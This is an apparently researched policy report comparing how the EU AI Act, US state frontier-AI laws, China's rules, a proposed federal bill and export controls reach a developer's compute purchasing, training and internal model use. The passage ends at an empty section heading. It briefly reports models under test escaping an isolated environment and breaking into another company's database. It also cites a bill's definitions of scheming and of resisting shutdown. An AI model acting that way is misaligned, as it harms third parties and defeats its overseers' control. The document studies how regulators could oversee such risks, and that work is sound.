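# Which functions of an AI developer a safety regulator covering deployed products can reach

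## What a product regulator covers and what an AI developer does before release

A product regulator is a public authority whose powers depend on somebody selling a product, releasing it or putting it to use. Much ordinary consumer protection works this way. An agency that oversees household appliances can buy a toaster in a shop, test it, order a recall and fine the manufacturer, but it usually has no authority over a prototype that never leaves the workshop. Many AI safety rules follow the same pattern. But by the time a company offers a new AI model to customers, it has already paid for the chips, trained the model and typically let its own staff and software work with it for weeks or months.

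Buying computing hardware, running training and controlling who uses a model inside the company are central functions, which a developer carries out for all its products at once. How far a product regulator can reach into them depends partly on the law and partly on whether the regulator finds out what the developer is doing.

### Why the authority follows the product

After a model is released, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares European, Californian, New York and proposed US federal rules, points out that these signals reach a regulator whether or not the company cooperates, and that use inside the company produces none of them. The public first heard of Claude Mythos, a model by the US developer Anthropic, because a default setting on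 a badly configured website left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). By then some of Anthropic's staff had had access to an early version for about a month, going by the dates in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

A sale also gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. The EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places many of its duties on the provider, meaning the legal person that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Placing on the market means first making a model or system available on the EU market. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, including for the provider's own use. Lawyers therefore argue about how far the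 Act covers models that stay inside a company, which Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls an open question. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many systems, from an AI system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models and certain systems.

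A product's seller may have had little part in the decisions that made it risky. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude models and sell computing power to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

Product regulation rests on the assumption that an unreleased product endangers, at worst, the people working on it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives the example of General Motors letting its employees drive souped-up pickup trucks in a sealed arena, where they may wreck the trucks and hurt themselves without anyone outside noticing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is more like a new aeroplane that falls on bystanders during a test flight. He had in mind OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models under test, one of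 them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database of another company, Hugging Face.

There is still some case for waiting until release to regulate. A model that helps with research inside a laboratory is in use while it is still being developed, and Kwon and Casper concede that a badly drawn rule could burden legitimate research with compliance work.

### From the chips to the customer

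The work begins with compute, which means both the processing hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. Senior management usually decides how much to buy, because the contracts are large and long, and a cloud company or data-centre owner often keeps ownership of the machines. A contract records the arrangement. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, gives a rare view of what such contracts pay for. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of that went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, on training, research and internal use. Anthropic links its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance.

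A regulator could learn from those contracts how much capacity a developer has and when it arrives, but much less about its purpose, since Anthropic runs its hardware as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. The public version of Anthropic's prospectus also redacts the aggregate commitment, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reported. Suppliers' records are sometimes more informative. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced one agreement worth $1.25 billion a month to the prospectus of the supplier, SpaceX.

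The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data over weeks or months. Research leaders decide what to train and when. The engineers who operate the machines keep a log, typically recording how long the run lasted, how the model's error fell and when they saved a copy. No outside party except the hardware supplier needs to be involved, and outsiders may not see big decisions. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports, based on the prospectus, that Anthropic delayed training one powerful new model over security concerns.

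A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Further training, on chosen examples and with rewards for completed tasks, teaches it how to respond to users and gives it many of its practical skills. Research teams control this stage too, and it produces datasets, scoring programs and saved versions of the model. The boundary between this stage and later ones is not sharp. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Pistillo, a growing number of staff used several snapshots of the model during late-stage training. Customers may also get a different model from the one trained this way. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected developers to hold back the original and distil it, using it to teach cheaper models that they then sell.

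Evaluation overlaps with both. The developer's safety and testing teams run it, sometimes with outsiders. OpenAI, for example, gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, three weeks with GPT-5 before release. The teams record the results in a safety assessment, whose quality depends on the tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

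Internal use means that a developer's own staff or software uses its model, whether or not the company releases it. Some writers define it more narrowly, as use of a model that only the developer can access. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the narrower definition because a model sold to the public may also be writing training code or generating training data inside the company. Research, security and infrastructure managers usually decide who gets access and with which permissions, which can go well beyond a customer's. Kwon and Casper's examples include access to private code, the ability to launch training runs, and model versions that comply with any request.

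The records here are access logs and monitoring data, if the company keeps them. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer could use such material to disclose roughly how many employees have access, how long the model works without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A regulator with those figures would know a good deal about the risk without seeing any code.

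The last step is release, which product and legal staff prepare and for which a sales company signs up customers. Most of the record is public, including the terms of use, prices and usually a system card, in which the developer describes the model and its safety tests.

### How long a model stays inside

The earlier steps matter because the model inside a developer is often ahead of anything on sale. An early version of Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it. Delaney and colleagues put the gap for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months. For GPT-5, the gap was at least the three weeks that METR had the model, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that OpenAI had its speech generator,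 Voice Engine, available internally for over a year before releasing it. These are single cases that happen to have become public, and they show how long each model was available internally but not how much better it was than the products of the day.

The evidence on that second point is thinner. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. Axios based its report on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, but they are anonymous and Business Today's account is second-hand.

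Some models are never released. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by software agents, Axios reported, but the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic's risk report describes a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A duty that begins at release would never apply to this model. More such cases may follow. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Participants thought developers would keep these models internal to gain a head start in research. Commercial pressure and leaks make this less likely, and 20 interviews are a small base for a forecast.

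### An example group

An invented developer made up of four companies makes the rules easier to compare. A Delaware parent owns the other three and sets their budgets. A California subsidiary trains the models and holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A Texas subsidiary leases data centres, and an Irish subsidiary sells the product. The four are affiliates, meaning that for any two of them, either one controls the other or the same owner controls both.

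| When | What happens | Company | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Lease of 100,000 chips | Texas subsidiary, on the parent's budget | Lease contract |
| March to end of May | 90 days of training | California subsidiary | Training log |
| From June | Internal use, with evaluation alongside | California subsidiary | Access log, safety assessment |
| October | Release in the EU and the US | Irish subsidiary | Customer contracts, system card |

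The size of the training run follows from the timetable. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 chips supply about 7.8 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, could plausibly sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the training compute of the system that Kwon and Casper use to illustrate internal research automation under a proposed federal law.

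A product regulator first deals with this group in October, through the Irish subsidiary. By then the lease is nine months old and the group has been using the model internally for four months. The Irish subsidiary made none of the earlier decisions and may have few of the records.

### Four questions for every function

A regulator may have the power to know about each of a developer's functions, examine it, set conditions on it or stop it. These powers are separate, and the American laws and bills show how easily a regulator can have one without the next.

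In July, the regulator may not know that the California subsidiary's model exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which an authority needs facts about compute, capability and use to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel a developer to provide them until it has jurisdiction. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register. The state then knows who the developers are, but the register does not list the models they run internally.

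Examining a function means checking the company's account of it against the underlying material. Laws in California and New York require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use, by default every three months. An official who reads the California subsidiary's summary in September sees what the subsidiary chose to write about its model, but not the test results and incident logs, which stay with the company. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for verifying what a developer submits.

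A regulator setting conditions could, for instance, tell the California subsidiary that only 50 named employees may use the model, or that a person must approve every change the model makes to training code. Under the two state laws, the developer sets its own conditions. Delaney and colleagues note that the developer must describe its precautions and follow its own plan, but that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan's contents.

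A regulator can have strong powers to examine a model without being able to stop its use. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its prohibition on deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. On Kwon and Casper's reading, officials could obtain the California subsidiary's weights in July, conclude that the model was dangerous, and have no power under the bill to end its use inside the company.

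## The event that starts a regulator's authority

A regulator can use its powers over a developer only after an event brings the developer, or one of its models, under the law. Legislators have mostly used three kinds of trigger: the release of a product, a training run above a set amount of compute, and the developer's size, measured by revenue. The EU and China rely mainly on release. California, New York and Illinois first apply their laws at a compute threshold, reserve heavier duties for developers with large revenues, and require a public report on each model only when it is released.

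### Release in the EU and China

Article 2 sets the scope of the EU AI Act. The July 2026 amendments did not change its paragraphs 1 and 8, judging by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The list of those covered by the EU AI Act in Article 2(1) begins with providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The Act applies wherever the provider is located, so it covers a Californian company that sells in Europe. A system can come under the Act when its provider places it on the market or first uses it itself in the EU, but for a model on its own, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. Payment is not required, because the definition of making a model available includes giving it away in the course of business.

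Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Other EU law still applies, and the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Act can therefore apply to a developer that tries an unfinished system on members of the public in Lyon, even if the developer calls the trial research. The European Commission's public explanation of the Act describes the exemption as covering research, development and prototyping before release on the market. That summary omits the words "put into service", which matter to a company that uses a system without selling it.

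Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption that does not expire at release. It covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read it narrowly. They think a model built for safety experiments would qualify, but a commercial developer could not use the exemption for a model that speeds up work on its next product.

According to Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles.) When the developer later places that model on the market, the duties apply in full, despite the earlier exemption.

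Some of those duties concern work that the developer finished long before they took effect. The Commission lists technical documentation and a published summary of the content used for training, and for the most advanced models it adds risk assessment, evaluations and cybersecurity. A developer that didn't keep track of its data during training would struggle to write an accurate summary later. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to keep good records during training and lets the AI Office learn about the training afterwards, but it gives the Office no general authority over the work while it is under way.

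Recital 97 also covers developers that never offer the model on its own. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market" (quoted in Kwon and Casper). A company that launches a chatbot built on its own model has therefore placed that model on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether a tool used only by the company's own staff has the same effect.

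China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023, apply once someone uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2, which sets this scope, explicitly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the domestic public. The exemption has no compute ceiling or time limit. Under the 2023 text, a Chinese laboratory could train an extremely powerful model and use it for its own research for years, or sell it only abroad, without ever coming under the Measures, though other Chinese laws might still apply.

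### A quantity of compute

The American state laws set a threshold for training compute, which a developer can exceed without selling anything. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is roughly one that learned from broad data and can do many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, although neither stage would exceed it alone.

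In California, starting a training run can be enough to bring a company under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or "intends to use", the required compute. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is therefore a frontier developer on the first day of the run. Because the definition of a frontier model is in the past tense, a company's lawyer could argue that no frontier model exists yet on that day and the duties have nothing to apply to. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make the words "intends to use" almost pointless.

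New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has almost word for word the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's client note, gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. The Act adds a territorial limit, covering a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before doing any of these things in the state, so a company planning to train a frontier model there has to identify itself before training starts.

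Illinois passed SB 315 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls its thresholds "materially identical" to those of California and New York. The engrossed bill, the text as it left the first chamber, differs slightly on timing. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough compute, and does not contain the words "intends to use". A developer could therefore argue that the law applies to it only once the training run has passed 10²⁶ operations.

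For the example group, the difference is about a month. Its 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. On Latham & Watkins' reading, there would presumably be no difference. Illinois requires disclosure statements from January 2027, but a large developer need not publish a safety framework until January 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

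According to the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills took their high compute thresholds from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and requires a notification, at a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

A compute threshold measures the size of the training effort, which is only a rough guide to danger. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered some foundation models below the threshold, but its authors removed them to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

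A developer's intentions are also hard to verify, because only the developer knows how large a training run it plans, and outsiders cannot easily measure one in progress. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether anyone else can check.

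### The developer's revenue

All three states also define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A supermarket chain with billions in sales is therefore not covered unless it trains a frontier model.

What a state can require of a developer depends on whether the developer counts as large. Under SB 53, every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. In New York and Illinois, only large developers have to file the disclosure statement, and Illinois also requires them to have a yearly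 independent audit. Lawmakers raised the threshold in the California bill from $100 million to $500 million as a compromise to meet opponents' concerns.

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because companies keep audited accounts, and the test spares small firms from paperwork they could not afford. But it makes a developer's duties depend on sales again. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing has no revenue, even if it spends $2 billion on one training run. California would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a framework or send summaries about internal use, even though all its models are internal. The test also applies with a delay. A developer whose sales for 2028 pass $500 million in February of that year becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029.

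### An early claim with a late prohibition

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate, applies at an earlier stage of development than any of the state laws. It covers anyone, regardless of revenue, who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10²⁶ operations for interstate or foreign commerce. "Taking steps to initiate a training run" is enough to be covered, and leasing the chips for a particular run could arguably count as such a step.

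The bill also defines the risks broadly. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks rules its operators have set, or resists shutdown. "Scheming behavior" means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. An unsuccessful attempt at either counts as an adverse incident. None of these definitions requires the system to have a customer, and much of the behavior they cover could happen inside a laboratory during training or internal use.

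But section 4(b) prohibits only deployment outside the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill enforces its rules only at release.

That conclusion is too strong, because section 4(c) sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating the duty to participate in the federal evaluation programme, as well as for a prohibited deployment. A developer that refused a request for its model weights from 1 July to 30 September would face at least $92 million in fines, even if it had released nothing. Kwon and Casper's argument about the circular problem of detection is stronger, since the Department of Energy cannot ask for materials from a developer it does not know about.

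Even at release the prohibition is limited, because a developer may deploy a system if it has participated in the programme and supplied the materials the department asked for. The bill does not require the system to pass any test. Officials could evaluate the model, report serious dangers, and still have no power under section 4(b) to keep it off the market. They could recommend stronger rules to Congress, and the bill asks them to do so within 360 days of enactment.

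A February 2026 copy of AGORA's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed the bill as not enacted. A much larger draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a title on AI systems with headings for the same duty to participate and the same evaluation programme.

### The example group's first month under each law

The example group's timetable shows how far apart these triggers are. Suppose the timetable falls in 2028, when all the enacted state laws are in force, and the new model is the group's first above 10²⁶ operations. The group earned more than $500 million from older products in 2027. Nobody in New York or Illinois works with the new model before its release in October, when customers in both states get access.

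| Law | First month with a claim on the new model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | March | The California subsidiary starts a run intended to exceed 10²⁶ operations |
| New York RAISE Act | October | The group deploys the model in New York |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | October | The group deploys the model in Illinois |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(1) | October | The group places the model on the EU market |
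| China's 2023 Interim Measures | None | The group offers no service to the public in China |
| Proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | March at the latest, arguably January | The group takes steps to start the training run |

California has limited authority over the subsidiary in March. The subsidiary must publish a framework for its frontier models, including how it secures unreleased weights, and the state can seek a penalty if the subsidiary does not follow it. But California has no register of developers, so an official there might not learn of the run until much later.

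New York and Illinois have compute triggers like California's, but their claims to authority begin seven months later because of geography. The group has to file its disclosure statements before it deploys, so the two states will receive some paperwork shortly before customers get the model. A single early user could bring the date forward. If a researcher spends June working with the model from a flat in Brooklyn, New York could argue that the model is already operating in part in the state.

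The EU date could also be earlier. A trial with members of the public in Dublin in August would fall outside the research exclusion, and the notification duty for very large models might apply even earlier. Article 2(1) also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if somebody uses the system's output in the EU. The AI Office could try to rely on this if the Irish subsidiary used work the internal system produced in July. These possibilities are all less certain than the October release.

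When the Texas subsidiary signs its lease for 100,000 chips in January, none of the enacted laws in the table gives any authority power over the new model.

### Whether a developer can simply wait

Release has several advantages as a trigger. It usually happens in public on a known date, so the regulator and the company rarely need to argue about whether it has occurred. Internal use often has no such date. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can pass gradually from experiments to work the company depends on, with no single moment that looks like deployment. A release trigger also leaves researchers alone while they try out ideas, most of which will never become products. And because the EU's duties apply in full at release, a developer that skipped its safety work or record-keeping eventually faces the consequences.

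The problem is that the developer chooses the release date. If the example group delays release until October 2029 but keeps using the model inside its California subsidiary, the EU, New York and Illinois claims in the table all start a year later, while California's still starts in March 2028.

The danger is limited because few developers could keep all their models off the market for long while paying for expenses such as a lease on 100,000 chips. But a developer can keep selling last year's model and reserve its strongest one for its own research, as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic kept the model internal to avoid regulation, but a release-based law does not reach an unreleased model, whatever the reason for withholding it.

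Distillation makes partial waiting even easier. If the group uses its large model to teach a smaller one and releases only the smaller one in October, the EU's duties apply to the smaller model. Its training-data summary would presumably mention that another model had generated some of the data, and the AI Office might first learn of the larger model this way. California's law would have applied to the larger model since March, because it does not depend on which of the two the group sells.

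The two main arguments for starting a regulator's authority at release are that it protects research and that a release has a clear date. Both are weak when the alternative is a threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold excludes almost all AI research, and New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The argument about clarity is better, but a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips also has a definite start, which the engineers record in their log. Unlike a release, however, the start of a training run is visible to hardly anyone outside the company. New York and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to register, although neither state's statute expressly requires the disclosure statement to list individual training runs.

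## Compute purchasing

When the example group's Texas subsidiary signs its lease for 100,000 chips in January, there is no model to test. But an official who read the lease would learn the number and type of chips, where they will be located and how long the group will have them. From this, the official could work out the largest training run the group could attempt.

### From a lease to a training run

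Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give developers a short formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is the peak number of operations one chip can perform per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reach. It is well below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

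The Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, or roughly 10¹⁵. The example group's rate of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for 100,000 chips therefore corresponds to 40% utilisation. At that rate, the chips pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, and the American states' threshold after 29 days.

An outsider has no easy way of knowing the utilisation, and the result is proportional to it:

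| Utilisation | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 | 39 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 2.9 | 29 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.3 | 23 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

For a run this large, such errors change when the group crosses a threshold, but not whether it does. Utilisation would have to fall below 13% for the 90-day run to stay under 10²⁶ FLOP. Smaller runs are harder to classify. The Commission lets developers choose their own method if they document their assumptions and believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

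The number format can affect a compute estimate more than utilisation does. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts operations the same at any precision. An official who assumed 16-bit training when the developer used 8-bit could therefore underestimate the compute by about half.

The largest uncertainty is how many of the chips the group will use for the training run. About 32,000 could pass 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, but the group could also use all 100,000 to serve customers. The lease therefore gives only an upper limit on the run's compute. A regulator could get the number of chips, their type and the lease term from the contract, but would need the developer to supply the length of the run, the number of chips assigned to it, the number format and the expected utilisation.

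Even then, the legal count covers only part of what the hardware does. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should include the operations a model performs to generate private training data, even for samples they later discard. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that only help to score the main model's answers, and the training of a larger model that they use for distillation. If the example group distils its model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total need not include any of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the larger one. A developer that declares a modest figure despite a very large lease has therefore not necessarily misreported anything, but the difference is a good reason to ask what the rest of the capacity was for.

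### What the AI Office can ask about hardware

The EU AI Act touches on compute purchasing in Recital 112, which states that training a general-purpose model takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the Act's threshold, and the Act uses this to justify requiring them to notify the Commission early. Early notice matters most for models that developers plan to release openly, because corrective measures are harder once anyone can download the weights.

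The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and a calculation like the one above would probably be enough. None of this requires the developer to submit a contract, and the recital itself imposes no duties.

The technical documentation is a second route. Annex XI, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires developers to record the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can request this record and use it to estimate how much hardware the developer used. If the example group declares 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, the Office can divide the compute by the time and infer that the group used roughly 100,000 H100s or equivalent chips. A metered energy figure would help check that estimate. But developers that do not know their energy consumption may estimate it from the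 compute, in which case the figure provides no independent check. The annex does not require developers to record the supplier, the price or the capacity they bought for other purposes.

The third route is security. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". When a developer rents its data centre, much of that protection depends on the landlord's guards, locks and staff checks, and the lease or a related agreement should set out who is responsible for them. An official checking compliance would have good reason to ask for those clauses. The price and any option to expand have little to do with security, so the developer could argue for redacting them.

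When the Commission considers whether to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, Annex XIII allows it to use estimated training cost, time or energy as an indication of compute. That might justify asking what the developer paid.

According to its guidelines, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to request information, evaluate models, request measures such as mitigation or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore probably obtain a compute contract when it needs one to check a declared figure or a security arrangement. But no provision described here requires a developer to submit the contract unasked or lets the Office object to the purchase. If the Office had the example group's model recalled from the European market, the Texas subsidiary would still have its 100,000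 chips.

### American attempts to count clusters and identify customers

For a short time, the US federal government had a reporting rule based on computing power, which applied whether or not a company had sold an AI product. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A company that acquired a cluster of that capacity had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if nobody had yet decided what to train on it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

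The example group's lease is almost exactly at the second threshold, since 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each have a combined peak of 10²⁰. At the more exact figure of 989 trillion per chip, the group could lease about 1,100 more chips before having to report. The order counted theoretical capacity regardless of utilisation, and an official can calculate that capacity from an invoice and a data sheet.

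In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly. American companies would have had to notify the department of training runs and clusters above thresholds of the same size, including any planned for the next six months, and then answer follow-up questions. The example group, with a lease in January and a run due to start in March, would have had to disclose both at about the time it signed the contract, earlier than under any of the enacted state laws. The proposal gave the department no power to refuse the purchase.

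President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal. California's threshold is in a statute, so the legislature would have to repeal it to remove the threshold.

A related idea is to require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do. This would cover developers that own no chips. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation for two Washington research centres, suggest it as a fairly light obligation, along with a requirement that these customers declare how they plan to use the compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version, under which American cloud providers would verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. This too was still a proposal when Biden left office. The department would have learned nothing from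 it about the example group's California subsidiary, which is an American customer.

Toner and Fist also expect evasion. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and some customers respond by splitting a large payment into several small ones. A developer could likewise split its work among several providers. Training a frontier model across separate sites is much harder than splitting a payment, but strict rules for large clusters would give developers a reason to get better at distributed training.

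### Export controls

The US government's most detailed information on chip purchases now comes from export law, which has a different purpose from product safety regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, restricts sales of advanced chips to China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that, until recently, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but appeared to be able to rent time on them in third countries. Chips went to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where the importer and the eventual user could be unrelated companies.

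BIS responded with an interim rule on remote access, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the restricted countries. A company is from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

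The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure, about 750, from TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would need more than a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The export agency's limit therefore applies at far smaller quantities of compute than any of the AI safety laws do.

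The rule also creates new records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects exporters to keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. For five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, the rule requires a licence for the chips themselves but exempts recipients with an American parent if BIS receives monthly reports. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, quantity and processing performance.

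If the example group put its 100,000 chips in Malaysia instead of Texas, BIS would receive a report early in the month after the transaction. The report would name the Delaware parent and give the number of chips, which is most of what the calculation above requires. Putting the chips in Texas would produce no such report, because no American company would have exported them.

Licences can reveal a purchase even earlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records, released that month by a congressional committee chairman, which show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. None of the chips had shipped as of May, so officials knew the intended quantities before the buyers had the hardware. The figures don't show what Tencent or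 Alibaba would have trained.

BIS can also refuse a licence, which makes it the only authority discussed in this section that can block a purchase. It bases its decisions on national security, foreign policy and the risk that chips will end up with a prohibited user. The considerations listed in National Law Review do not include how carefully the buyer tests its models. A safety regulator could make good use of BIS's data but could not rely on its grounds for refusal.

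The legal basis of the remote-access rule is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. If a court disagreed, the controls on physical shipments would presumably survive, but BIS could lose its claimed authority over rented computing power.

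Malaysia may soon have something closer to a general register. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a rule would cover both American and Chinese developers.

### When somebody else owns the machines

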